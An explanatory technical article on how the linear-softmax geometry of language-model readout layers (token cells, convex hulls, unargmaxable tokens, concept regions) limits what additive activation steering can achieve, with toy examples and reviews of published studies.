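# How the geometry of softmax readout layers limits what activation steering can achieve

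## What is a readout layer, and what does activation steering do to it?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, the network encodes the text so far as a vector, which is a list of a few thousand numbers. The readout layer then converts that vector into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. Activation steering changes what the model writes without retraining it. While the model runs, someone adds a fixed vector to its internal state, hoping to push the text towards a concept such as joy, refusal or medicine. The added vector can affect the next token only through the readout layer, so the geometry of that layer limits what steering can do.

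### From a prompt to a list of probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector for each token of the prompt and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network works on each position separately. Both parts compute a vector for each position and add it to the vector already there. The residual stream is this running sum at one position, and its value after a given layer is the hidden state h at that layer.

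As *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out, each layer adds a vector to the residual stream, but that vector depends non-linearly on the layer's input. A vector inserted halfway up therefore changes what the later layers add, and we can't work out its final effect from the architecture alone. Only the last step, the readout, is linear in its input.

Before the readout comes a final normalisation, which rescales the hidden state to a standard size. The result is the final state, x. For each token i the readout stores an unembedding vector w_i of the same length as x, and it gives the token a score, its logit:

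ℓ_i = w_i·x + b_i

The dot product w_i·x multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products, so it is large when x is long and points the same way as w_i. The constant b_i is an output bias, which many models lack. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(ℓ_i) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves these probabilities as they were, because the constant cancels in the fraction. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, use this freedom to subtract the average unembedding vector from all the others during training, which leaves every prediction unchanged. Only differences between logits count, then, and for two tokens i and j the formula gives

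log(p_i / p_j) = (w_i − w_j)·x + b_i − b_j

The right-hand side is linear in x, so the final states at which two tokens tie form a flat surface. Such surfaces divide the space of final states into token cells, one for each token that can rank first.

For example, a toy readout might have two dimensions, no bias and a vocabulary of three tokens: "father" with the vector (1, 0), "mother" with (−1, 0) and "friend" with (0, 1). If the prompt "He is my" leads to the final state (2, 1), the logits are 2, −2 and 1, and softmax gives "father" 72%, "mother" 1% and "friend" 27%. A model that always takes the top token will write "father". One that samples from the probabilities will write "friend" about a quarter of the time, so a token can appear without being the most probable.

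Real readouts are far larger and have many more tokens per dimension. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 128,256 tokens, 4,096 dimensions and 32 layers, according to a copy of its configuration file on Hugging Face. Its unembedding vectors contain about 525 million numbers, and there are about 31 tokens per dimension. OpenAI's gpt-oss has 201,088 tokens and 2,880 dimensions, or about 70 tokens per dimension, according to lecture notes from Oakland University. DeepSeek-V4 has 129,280 tokens, 4,096 dimensions and 43 layers, according to the default settings in NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.config*. In each model, a few thousand coordinates determine more than a hundred thousand logits, so the logits cannot all move independently.

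DeepSeek-V4 keeps four parallel residual streams instead of the usual one and mixes them at every layer, as NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4* describes. Its readout layer is still standard and takes a single vector per position.

### Which models have an output bias

An output bias adds a fixed amount, b_i, to each token's logit, regardless of the context. The 2022 paper *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* writes the prediction as the product of a factor that depends on the context and a factor, exp(b_i), that does not. It proposes using the second factor to store how common each word is.

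Most open models have no output bias. In March 2024, a developer reviewing rasbt's *Separate out the biases* (2024), a proposed change to the model library LitGPT, checked the library's configurations and found an output bias only in Microsoft's Phi models. The later Phi-mini-MoE and Phi-3.5-MoE also have one, according to copies of their configurations on Hugging Face. Among other recent models, the code for Qwen3-Next on GitCode explicitly turns the bias off, and the serving software vLLM builds the output layers of gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4 without one. In general, vLLM adds an output bias only if the model's files contain one.

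A model without an output bias can still add a similar constant to each logit. The readout of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has no output bias, as the code in Modular's *Language model head* shows, but its final normalisation adds a learned vector c to every state. Each logit therefore contains a term w_i·c that is the same for every prompt. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that this term tracks word frequency in the smallest GPT-2, which is much the same role that the 2022 proposal gave b_i. Llama models have neither an output bias nor a normalisation bias. A user's post, *No Biases for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct*, reports no bias in any of that model's 255 stored arrays.

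Some of Google's Gemma models add one more step, soft-capping, which replaces each logit ℓ with c·tanh(ℓ/c) to keep it between −c and c. Stollenwerk and colleagues describe it for Gemma 2 with c = 30, and a copy of the Gemma 4 E2B configuration on Hugging Face has the same value. Because tanh is increasing, the cap never changes which token ranks first. But it compresses large gaps between logits, so the linear formula for log(p_i / p_j) holds only for the scores before the cap.

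### Adding a vector

Additive steering replaces a hidden state h at some layer by

h + αv

where v is the steering vector, the same for every prompt, and the number α is the steering strength. The readout itself stays as it was: no w_i or b_i changes. Only its input moves.

The effect is easiest to follow when the vector is added directly to the final state. Token i's logit becomes w_i·(x + αv) + b_i, which is its old logit plus α(w_i·v). Each token's logit therefore changes linearly with the strength α, with slope w_i·v. In the toy readout, let v be (−1, 0), which points from "father" towards "mother". A strength of 4 moves the state from (2, 1) to (−2, 1) and swaps the two words' probabilities, so "mother" now has 72% and "father" 1%, while "friend" is back at 27%. At strength 2, however, the state is (0, 1) and "friend" comes first with 58%. Its own logit has not changed, but the logit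 of "father" has fallen below it and that of "mother" has not yet risen above it.

In practice, people mostly steer at a middle layer. The skip connections, which carry the residual stream past each layer, still bring αv to the end, but the added vector also changes what the later layers compute, and the final normalisation rescales the total. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) writes the result as LN(h + αv + R(α)), where LN is the normalisation and R(α) is the resulting change in the later layers' outputs. The paper adds the vector at every position of the prompt and mentions steering only the last token as the alternative.

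The vector usually comes from one of two recipes. The first is the difference of means. Run the model on texts that show the concept and on texts that do not, record the hidden states at the chosen layer, average each group, and subtract:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

According to Taimeskhanov and colleagues, Turner and colleagues took the difference from a single pair of prompts in 2023, Rimsky and colleagues averaged over many hand-written prompts in 2024, and Chen and colleagues had a language model produce the material in 2025. Taimeskhanov and colleagues follow the last approach. They instruct Gemma 3 12B to write 500 responses of 300 tokens each that display the concept, and they average over all the tokens of each response. For the negative group, they use either 500 responses that display the opposite concept or 500 texts that the model to be steered writes from an empty prompt. This choice affects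 v, because comparing joyful text with gloomy text should isolate mood fairly well, while comparing it with arbitrary text probably also picks up whatever else sets the joyful responses apart, such as being answers to an instruction.

A linear probe is the other source. A probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states to detect a concept. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, define it by the usual formula of logistic regression,

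P(concept | h) = σ(β·h + β₀)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, β is the vector of the probe's weights and β₀ is an offset. Steering with the probe means using β as v. The probe's score then goes up by α‖β‖², so a large enough α is sure to convince the probe. Whether the model's output follows is another matter, since that depends on how β lines up with the unembedding vectors, which had no part in training the probe.

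A probe and the difference of means, μ₊ − μ₋, can give different directions from the same data. If the two groups of hidden states have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ (a table of how the coordinates vary together), the best probe direction is Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). This points the same way as the difference of means when each group varies equally in all directions. When the variation is unequal, the probe gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept, while the difference of means makes no such adjustment.

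### Why a concept becomes a set of tokens

The readout produces only token probabilities, so locating a concept in the space of final states requires choosing which tokens count as expressing it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues divide the vocabulary into separate sets of equal size, one per concept. Park and colleagues use pairs of words that differ only in the concept. For the step from male to female, "father" pairs with "mother", and "friend" belongs to no pair. With these pairs, a clean intervention would move all the probability that leaves "father" to "mother" and keep the probability of "friend" unchanged. Any departure from this is off-target change, and steering the toy readout at strength 2 causes a lot of it.

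When a concept is a set of tokens, its concept region is the set of final states where one of those tokens is the most probable or, under a second definition, where their combined probability exceeds a stated threshold. The two definitions can give different answers. If thirty near-synonyms have a probability of 2% each, they total 60%, but an unrelated token at 10% is still more probable than any of them.

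Treating a concept as a set of tokens is a simplification. Some tokens are fragments that begin many unrelated words, and others change their meaning with the context, as "cold" does between a weather report and a medical note. A more serious problem is that much of what people want from steering does not show in any single token. A sarcastic reply may use the same words as a sincere one, and a persona emerges over whole paragraphs made up mostly of common words and punctuation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a well-defined set of tokens. Rather than use such sets to detect a concept in their experiments, they sample 32 continuations for each of 12 prompts and have a second language model judge whether the concept is present in each continuation.

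A limit on single tokens therefore does not directly apply to personas and tones. A model that can never rank some token first may still be able to produce the same word from smaller tokens. The token-level account works best for concepts that a single word choice determines, like the gender of a noun or the language of the next word.

### What it means for steering to reach a concept

"Can steering reach this concept?" may mean three different things.

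In the weakest sense, a desired output is achievable if some final state produces it. Whether such a state exists depends only on the unembedding vectors and biases, and on the normalisation if it restricts which final states can occur. If none exists, no steering vector v, prompt or retraining of the earlier layers can produce the output while the readout stays the same.

Even when some state gives the desired output, a fixed direction may not reach it. For a single prompt with final state x, the direction x* − x always leads to a chosen state x* that gives that output. But steering uses the same direction v for every prompt, so it works on a given prompt only if the line x + αv enters the concept region. In the toy readout, the direction (−1, 0) takes the state (2, 1) to "mother" at some strength, but (0, −1) never does, because it lowers "friend" and leaves "father" four points ahead of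 "mother".

In the more demanding sense that matters to users of the method, one vector must bring out the concept from most prompts, at a workable strength, without spoiling the rest of the output. Suppose a second prompt puts the toy model's final state at (2, 5), where "friend" has a probability of 95%. A strength of 4, which worked for the first prompt, again swaps the probabilities of "father" and "mother", but "mother" ends up with only 5%. Making "mother" the most likely word takes a strength above 7. To judge whether steering works in this sense, one needs to know, besides the readout's vectors, where real prompts put the final state and how much off-target change the user will accept.

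A yes in the third sense implies a yes in the other two, and a no in the first implies a no in the other two, but the reverse implications don't hold. In the toy readout, some final state puts "mother" first, and moving along (−1, 0) reaches such a state from both prompts, but no single strength works well for both. A strength of 4 is too little for the second prompt, while any strength above 7 raises "mother" to more than 98% on the first prompt and lowers "friend" from 27% to less than 2%.

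## Which tokens can be ranked first at all?

In the toy readout, "father", "mother" and "friend" can each rank first, but a larger readout may contain tokens that cannot rank first for any final state. Whether a token can rank first depends only on the readout, so anyone with a model's weights can look for tokens that cannot, without running the model.

### The shape of a token cell

Token i ranks first at the final state x when its logit is higher than that of every other token j. Moving everything that depends on x to one side gives

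(w_i − w_j)·x > b_j − b_i  for all j ≠ i

For a single j, this inequality describes a half-space, meaning everything on one side of the flat surface where i and j tie. That surface is perpendicular to w_i − w_j. The cell of token i is the overlap of these half-spaces, one for each other token. Llama 3.1 8B has 128,255 half-spaces per cell, in 4,096 dimensions.

A token's cell is convex because it is an intersection of half-spaces, each of which contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. If "mother" ranks first at two final states, it also ranks first at every state on the segment between them. A cell therefore has no holes or separate pieces, and along any straight line a token ranks first over one unbroken stretch or not at all.

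One can also picture the cells as regions of nearness. Expanding the squared distance from x to w_i, and then subtracting ‖w_i‖² + 2b_i, gives

‖x − w_i‖² − (‖w_i‖² + 2b_i) = ‖x‖² − 2(w_i·x + b_i)

Since ‖x‖² is the same for every token, the token with the highest logit is the one with the smallest value of ‖x − w_i‖² − (‖w_i‖² + 2b_i). This is the squared distance from x to the token's site, w_i, minus the token's weight, ‖w_i‖² + 2b_i. Assigning each x to the token with the smallest value divides the space into a power diagram. *Few-Shot Learning as Cluster-Induced Voronoi Diagrams* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes linear classifiers in this way, and a readout layer is a linear classifier with one class per token.

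If all the weights are equal, they cancel, and x belongs to the nearest site. This is an ordinary Voronoi diagram, like a map that assigns every house to its nearest post office. In a readout without biases, the weights are equal only if all unembedding vectors have the same length. Every token with a unique vector would then have a cell, because each site is nearest to itself. If the weights are unequal, the boundaries of a heavily weighted token's cell move outwards, sometimes past a neighbour's site, and a lightly weighted token may have no cell.

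The choice of sites is a convention, and different choices can describe the same cells. Ma and colleagues put the sites at w_i/2, which gives a Voronoi diagram when b_i = −‖w_i‖²/4. If the sites are the w_i themselves, the condition is b_i = −‖w_i‖²/2, up to a constant shared by all tokens. Adding the same vector to every w_i also moves the sites, but it changes all logits equally, so the cells stay the same.

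### Corners of the hull

Without biases, the right-hand side of each inequality is zero, so multiplying x by a positive number does not change whether the inequality holds. Every cell is therefore a cone with its tip at the origin, so a cell that contains x also contains the ray from the origin through x. The direction of the final state determines which token ranks first, and its length affects only how far apart the probabilities are. If a final normalisation only fixes the length of the final state, every token that could rank first without it still can.

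Take four tokens in two dimensions, with no biases:

A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, −1), D = (0.2, 0.2)

At the final state (x₁, x₂), their logits are x₁, x₂, −x₁ − x₂ and 0.2x₁ + 0.2x₂. Three boundaries start at the origin and run to the upper right along (1, 1), steeply down to the right along (1, −2), and up to the left along (−2, 1). A ranks first in the wedge on the right and B in the wedge at the top, each 108 degrees wide. C ranks first in the remaining 143 degrees at the lower left.

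D has no cell because its vector equals 0.4A + 0.4B + 0.2C. At every final state, D's logit is the same weighted average of the other three logits, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Even the final state (0.2, 0.2), which points in the same direction as D's vector, gives D a logit of 0.08 and A and B logits of 0.2 each.

The convex hull gives a general test. In two dimensions, it is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around pins at the vectors. Here it is the triangle ABC, with D inside. Any vector in the hull of the others is a weighted average of them, so its token can never rank strictly first.

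The converse also holds. Suppose w_i lies outside the hull of all the other vectors, and let p be the nearest point of that hull. The final state x = w_i − p then ranks token i first, because the hyperplane through p perpendicular to x has the whole hull on it or on the side away from w_i. So without biases, a token has a full cell exactly when its vector is a corner of the convex hull and no other token has the same vector. A vector partway along an edge can at best tie for first, and two tokens with identical vectors tie with each other everywhere.

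The distance from w_i to p also limits how clearly the token can rank first. Pappalardo (2026), in *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs*, writes it as

d_i = max over ‖x‖ ≤ 1 of min over j ≠ i of (w_i − w_j)·x

For a final state of length R, token i's logit can therefore exceed the next-highest logit by at most R·d_i. If d_i is tiny, the token has a cell but can rank first there only by a small margin.

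### What an output bias changes

Now give D a bias of 1 and leave the others at zero. At the origin, D has a logit of 1 and the other tokens have 0, so D ranks first there. Comparing it with A, B and C in turn gives the limits of its cell:

4x₁ − x₂ < 5
4x₂ − x₁ < 5
x₁ + x₂ > −5/6

These describe a triangle around the origin with corners at (1.667, 1.667), (0.833, −1.667) and (−1.667, 0.833). Each corner lies on one of the three old spokes. D ranks first inside the triangle, and A, B and C keep the parts of their wedges outside it.

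D's cell is bounded because, in any direction from the origin, the logit of at least one of A, B and C rises faster than D's and eventually overtakes it, however large D's bias advantage. Similarly, far enough along x = w_i − p, a corner token's lead outgrows any difference in biases, so the token always has a cell, although the cell may begin a long way from the origin.

With biases, token i has no cell if and only if some weighted average of the other tokens' vectors equals w_i and the same average of their biases is at least b_i. In the example, that average of biases is zero, so any positive bias gives D a cell. A bias of 0.1 gives it a triangle a tenth as wide as a bias of 1 does.

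Biases also make the length of the final state matter. Every point in D's triangle is within 2.36 of the origin, so if normalisation fixed every final state at length 3, D could never rank first, even though it has a cell. At length 0.5, D would rank first for every prompt. Most open models have no output bias, so their cells are usually cones, but a constant vector added by the final normalisation, as in GPT-2, has a similar effect to a bias.

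A token with no cell can still be sampled. Without a bias, D's probability peaks at about 26%, near the state (0.23, 0.23). In a readout without biases, the probability of a token inside the hull can never exceed 50%, because some other token is always at least as probable.

### Stolen probability

The hull argument is older than modern language models. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, trace the problem to a 1967 paper by Thomas Cover. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) brought it to language models in *Stolen Probability*, whose title refers to the probability that words inside the hull lose to words on it. In their example, "America" should almost always follow "the United States of". If "America" had a short vector inside the hull, no final state could give it a probability near 1.

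They trained two kinds of small recurrent network on Wikipedia text, with 50, 100 or 200 dimensions. Exact hull software was too slow above ten dimensions, so they wrote an approximate detector for words inside the hull. In a ten-dimensional trial with known answers, nearly every word it flagged was inside the hull, but it missed about a third of the words inside.

For each network, they then took the 500 flagged words with the highest peak probabilities in the training text and averaged those peaks. In the stronger networks, which mix several softmaxes, the average was 0.4% at 50 dimensions, 8.6% at 100 and 40.0% at 200, compared with 76.5%, 92.9% and 97.3% for words outside the flagged group. A trigram model, which predicts from counts of three-word sequences and has no hull, reached 22.6% in the comparison at 100 dimensions, well above the network's 8.6% for flagged words. At 200 dimensions,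 the network's average for flagged words was higher than the trigram model's.

The detector flagged between 2,009 and 6,155 words per network, but these counts are poor evidence of how common the problem was, because Demeter and colleagues tuned the detector to flag at least 1,000. Some of the flagged words were probably not inside the hull, since an average peak of 40% is close to the 50% ceiling. The sharp gap at 50 and 100 dimensions is harder to dismiss.

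Even so, the damage to overall prediction was slight. Demeter and colleagues mixed trigram predictions into the 100-dimensional network wherever a flagged word was likely. On new text, this reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 645.6 to 306.7 for the flagged words, but only from 67.4 to 67.0 for all words together.

Their networks had output biases, which they ignored because a bias can change a word's probability only by a constant factor. This was reasonable for their 100-dimensional network, where biases averaged −0.13 for the flagged words and 0.02 for the rest, so they did not help the flagged words rank higher. But D's triangle shows that biases can't be ignored in general.

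### An exact test

Grivas and colleagues dealt with the biases and replaced the approximate detector with a linear programme. This is an optimisation problem in which the goal and all the constraints are linear, and a solver either finds the best solution or proves that none exists. To test token i, the programme looks for a final state x and a number r that

maximise r, subject to (w_j − w_i)·x + r‖w_j − w_i‖ ≤ b_i − b_j for all j ≠ i

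with r > 0 and every coordinate of x between −100 and 100. Here r is the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the cell, and x is its centre. For D with a bias of 1, the answer is a ball of radius 1.00 around (0.29, 0.29). For D without a bias, no solution exists.

The limit of 100 matters because a cell is useless if it lies further out than any final state the model actually produces. Grivas and colleagues ran 10 million sentence pairs through two of the affected translation models and found that no coordinate went beyond the limit.

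Solving such a programme for every token would have taken too long, so they first ran a faster search. It starts at x = w_i, the final state that equals the token's own vector. If some other token k ranks first there, the search reflects x across the surface where i and k tie:

x ← x − 2 · [(w_i − w_k)·x + b_i − b_k] / ‖w_i − w_k‖² · (w_i − w_k)

After the reflection, token i leads k by as much as k led i before. If a third token now ranks first, the search reflects again, up to 2,500 times. If the search finds a point where i ranks first, then i has a cell. Otherwise i may still have one, and solving the linear programme determines whether it does.

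A token can need several reflections even though it has a cell. Consider three tokens without biases at (2, 0), (1, 0.6) and (0, 1). The middle token is a corner of the hull, but at the state (1, 0.6) its logit is 1.36 and the first token's is 2. Its cell is a wedge only nine degrees wide, around the direction (1, 2), and the search takes four reflections to reach it. The post *A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp like tokens* calls such tokens "hard-to-speak", as opposed to unspeakable ones, which have no cell. Its author suspects that a model rarely learns to point away from a token's vector to produce that token.

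Grivas and colleagues found no unargmaxable tokens in the seven language models they tested, GPT-2 and six models of the BERT family. Their search took fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. They did find unargmaxable tokens in 13 of 143 translation models. All 13 came from a group of 32 Helsinki models with 512 dimensions and output biases. The worst affected, an Arabic-to-English model, had 184 such tokens.

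Almost all these tokens were rare or noisy, and most were single characters. Only two were word stems, "erecti" and the capitalised Russian stem of "preliminary". Both came from unusual ways of splitting text into tokens, and the models could spell the same words with other tokens. Grivas and colleagues therefore expected no visible effect on the translations.

### Why so few cells are empty

*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) points out that in high dimensions, random points are likely to be corners of their own hull, even when they far outnumber the dimensions. In two dimensions, most points in a random scatter lie inside the hull. Llama 3.1 8B has 31 tokens per dimension, but because the dimension is high, that ratio doesn't imply that many of its token vectors are inside the hull.

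Two random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. A vector's dot product with itself grows in proportion to the number of dimensions d, while its dot product with an unrelated vector typically grows only like √d. As d increases, each token therefore soon ranks first along its own vector. In a test by Grivas and colleagues with 10,000 random vectors, unargmaxable tokens disappeared above about 30 dimensions.

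The number of dimensions required should grow only with the logarithm of the vocabulary, because the chance that another token outranks the intended one falls exponentially as dimensions are added. By that rule, about 40 dimensions would be enough for Llama's 128,256 tokens, and the model has 4,096. If the vectors can be placed deliberately, two dimensions are enough for any vocabulary, because vectors on a circle are all corners of their convex hull and each can be ranked first. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that a suitable two-dimensional readout can also bring the top token's probability arbitrarily close to the right value. They prove only that such a readout exists, which leaves open where training puts the vectors of real models.

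Empty cells in a large model must therefore come from how training arranges the vectors. Tokens that rarely appear in the training text are the likely candidates, because training seldom rewards the model for ranking them first. The post *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random* looked for empty cells in GPT-J, an open model with 50,257 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is one of 133 odd tokens that became known because GPT models seemed unable to repeat many of them.

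The post reports a test of 3 million random directions that recorded which token came first in each. 510 tokens never did, including 85 of the 133 unusual tokens. When random vectors replaced GPT-J's, every token came first at least 16 times. But the 510 also included 72 of the first 93 tokens in the vocabulary, which are ordinary letters, digits and punctuation marks. Never coming first in a random sample is therefore weak evidence that a token cannot come first, because random sampling can easily miss a narrow cone in 4,096 dimensions. The test also assumed that GPT-J scores tokens with the same vectors it uses to read them in, and it left out any bias.

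### Checks on recent models

Pappalardo's November 2026 study is the most recent search for unargmaxable tokens. For each token, it looks for a final state that ranks that token first and, if it finds none, estimates how far the token's vector is from the hull of the other tokens' vectors. It counts a token as certainly unargmaxable only if its vector exactly matches another token's, so the total is a range when some cases remain open.

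Pappalardo was mainly interested in quantisation, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. Rounding moves the unembedding vectors onto a grid, where two tokens' vectors may land on the same point. The table gives the number of unargmaxable vectors before rounding and the number added by a common 8-bit rounding method.

| Model | Full precision | Added at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 0 |
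| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 264 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0 | 287 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | at most 1,401 | 834 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2,233 | 0 |

The two full-precision Qwen figures need careful interpretation. In the 1.5B model, 2,212 of the 2,233 vectors are exact duplicates. Their tokens can still tie for first place, and software that breaks ties by token number will output one token from each group of duplicates. In the 0.5B model, only four of the 1,401 vectors are exact duplicates. Nearly all the others belong to a tight cluster of short vectors whose tokens the model hardly saw in training, and 141 of the 1,401 are padding that corresponds to no text.

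At 8 bits, most of the tokens lost in the Llama models are reserved tokens, which ordinary text doesn't use. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, 550 of the 834 lost tokens are Thai. Thai tokens have short vectors in this model, with a median length of 0.30 against 0.46 for the whole vocabulary, and rounding merges many of them with the cluster. The bitsandbytes library and the public GPTQ files that Pappalardo inspected avoid this problem by keeping the readout at 16 bits, whereas GGUF files round it along with the rest of the model.

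All these models date from 2024 or earlier. No full check of a model released in 2025 or 2026 seems to be public. Finlayson and colleagues came closest with Olmo 3 8B, which has 100,352 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, but they tested whether the model could produce certain long rankings, not whether each token could come first. One linear programme took them two to three minutes, so running one per token would take 140 to 210 days. A full check is now practical, however, because Pappalardo's shortcuts handle a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens in minutes to a couple of hours on a consumer graphics card.

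Newer models could have more or fewer tokens that can never be ranked first than older models do. They have far more dimensions than random vectors would need for every token to be able to rank first, which suggests few such tokens. But a large multilingual vocabulary may leave many tokens with hardly any training, which could increase the number.

### How much failed steering can empty cells explain?

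On the evidence so far, tokens that can never rank first limit steering very little. People steer towards concepts such as joy, refusal or medicine, which common words can express, and none of the full-precision checks reports a common word without a cell. Some tokens are lost at 8 bits, but when Pappalardo checked Llama-3.2-1B and two of the Qwen2.5 models on 32 million positions of Wikipedia text, a lost token was never the correct next token. The strings of the lost Thai tokens appear about half a million times in that text, but inside longer words that the tokeniser splits differently.

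More than one token can also express a concept, so if one has no cell, a synonym may have one. Even if several tokens are unargmaxable, they can together hold most of the probability. For example, two tokens for the same concept with identical vectors can each approach 50%, although neither is ever strictly first.

The clearest exception comes from severe rounding. When one method was used to store GPT-2's weights in 3 bits, 175 tokens could no longer be ranked first, and 70 of them were digits, years or other numbers. In 400 Wikipedia documents, Pappalardo found 52 places where the original model correctly chose a digit that the rounded model could not rank first. No steering vector, at any strength, could correct the rounded model in those places. But few people would steer such a model, since even rounding to 4 bits raises GPT-2's perplexity from 51 to more than 300,000.

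Cells that exist but are hard to use may be a more common obstacle. In Qwen2.5-0.5B's cluster, neighbouring vectors are between 0.00001 and 0.0001 apart, and a token's distance from the hull is at most its distance from its nearest neighbour. Even at a final state of length 100, such a token's logit could exceed the next one's by at most 0.01, effectively a tie.

Even when a token has a cell, steering in the wrong direction can fail to reach it. In the example with vectors (2, 0), (1, 0.6) and (0, 1), steering from the origin along (1, 2) ranks the middle token first at any positive strength. Steering along the token's own vector, (1, 0.6), which someone might naturally try, never ranks it first, because the first token's logit rises faster.

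## What shape do concept regions have, and which ones touch?

A single token's cell is convex, but most concepts have several tokens, so their regions are unions of cells and may not be convex. In the toy readout, "father" is at (1, 0), "mother" at (−1, 0) and "friend" at (0, 1), and both "father" and "mother" express the concept "parent". The readout ranks "father" first at (2, 1) and "mother" first at (−2, 1), but it ranks "friend" first at their midpoint, (0, 1), so the parent region is not convex. That region covers 270 degrees around the origin, and the cell of "friend" covers the other 90.

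This parent region is still in one piece, because the cells of "father" and "mother" meet along the line that runs down from the origin. Adding a fourth token, "boss" at (0, −1), gives each token a 90-degree wedge, and the wedges of "father" and "mother" then meet only at the origin. If normalisation fixes the length of the final state, that state can't be at the origin. The parent region is then in two pieces, and any path between them passes through "friend" or "boss".

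For a concept with the token set S, the region consists of the states where

max over i in S of ℓ_i > max over j not in S of ℓ_j

Each side is a maximum of linear functions, so its graph is made of flat pieces and bends upwards where they meet. If S has more than one token, the bends on the left side can dent the region or split it into separate pieces. A straight steering line can then enter the region, leave it and enter it again, which can't happen with a single token. A linear probe always represents a concept as a half-space, so it can only approximate a region with a dent in it.

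### Convexity in trained networks

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts form convex regions in human mental representations. Convexity would make generalising easy, because anything between two examples of a concept would also be an example. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, looked for the same property in networks that handle images, sound, human movement, text and medical images.

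One of their two scores is close to a steering experiment. They take two inputs that the network puts in the same class and mark ten evenly spaced points on the line between the two hidden states at some layer. They then run the rest of the network from each point and count how many end up in that class. The other score follows paths through neighbouring data points instead of straight lines, since the hidden states of real inputs may lie on a curved surface.

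Concept regions were approximately convex in all five fields studied, and fine-tuning generally made them more convex. The more convex a class was before fine-tuning, the better the fine-tuned network tended to recognise it.

These results concern classes that each have their own output vector. In the last layer, such a class is a single cell, so its straight-line score is perfect by construction and only the scores from earlier layers are informative. "Parent" would also be convex in the last layer if it had its own vector. But a language model has to express it through "father", "mother" and other tokens, so its region is a union of cells, and as Tětková and colleagues point out, a union of convex sets need not be convex.

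### When two cells share a wall

Whether a concept's cells form one connected region depends on which of them share a wall. Two cells share a wall if, on part of the hyperplane where their tokens' logits are equal, those logits are higher than all the others.

Without biases, two cells share a wall exactly when the segment between their unembedding vectors is an edge of the convex hull and has no other token's vector on it. To see why, suppose tokens i and j tie at the state x, with higher logits than every other token. Then every other token's vector lies strictly on one side of the hyperplane through w_i and w_j perpendicular to x. The hyperplane touches the hull only along the segment from w_i to w_j, so that segment is an edge. Conversely, every edge has a hyperplane that touches the hull only there. If no other token's vector lies on the edge, the direction perpendicular to this hyperplane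 and pointing away from the hull gives a state where only i and j tie for first. The other logits stay lower after any small enough move along the tie surface, so the tie extends over a piece of wall.

In the three-token readout, the hull is a triangle and all three pairs of cells touch. Adding "boss" turns the hull into a square. "Father" and "mother" are now opposite corners, joined by a diagonal instead of an edge, so their cells no longer share a wall.

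With biases, the vectors need one more coordinate. Since

w_i·x + b_i = (w_i, b_i)·(x, 1)

each token becomes a point (w_i, b_i) with its bias as its height, and each final state becomes a direction that points partly upwards. Only the upper hull matters, meaning the part of the hull that is visible from above. Two cells share a wall exactly when the segment between their raised points is an edge of the upper hull, again with no other token's point on it.

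A bias can therefore create a wall. If "father" and "mother" each get a bias of 0.5 in the four-token readout, their logits tie at 0.5 at the origin, while those of "friend" and "boss" are 0. The "father" and "mother" cells then share a wall of length 1 between (0, −0.5) and (0, 0.5). The constant that GPT-2's final normalisation adds could not create a wall, because it only shifts every final state by the same vector.

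The linear programme that Grivas and colleagues used for single tokens needs only small changes to test a pair. It now looks for a state x and a number r that

maximise r, subject to
(w_i − w_j)·x + b_i − b_j = 0
(w_i − w_k)·x + b_i − b_k ≥ r for all k ≠ i, j

with every coordinate of x between −100 and 100, as before. Here r is the lead of the tied pair over the best of the other tokens. If the largest possible r is positive, the cells share a wall within those limits. For "father" and "mother" the answer is 100 in the three-token readout, at the state (0, −100). With "boss" added it is 0, and with the two biases it is 0.5.

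### Pairs that can never be the top two

If two tokens both have cells, the cells share a wall exactly when some state ranks the tokens as the top two. If they share a wall, a small step off it ranks one token first and the other second. Conversely, suppose there are no biases and the cells share no wall. Then some weighted average of the two tokens' vectors equals a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, just as the centre of the square is the midpoint of both diagonals. The same weighted averages of the logits are also equal, so the lower of the two tokens' logits can never exceed the highest of the others. The argument with biases is much the same.

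Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, found a case of this in ordinary vocabulary. Their example is a sentence in which a jester debates whether to bow to the woman or the king first and then decides on one of them. A good model should give "woman" and "king" the two highest probabilities. But suppose the unembedding vectors satisfy

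king + woman = queen + man

If the readout vectors for "king" and "woman" have the same sum as those for "queen" and "man", then the logits of the two pairs also have equal sums at every final state. So "king" and "woman" can't both have higher logits than "queen" and "man", however many dimensions the model has.

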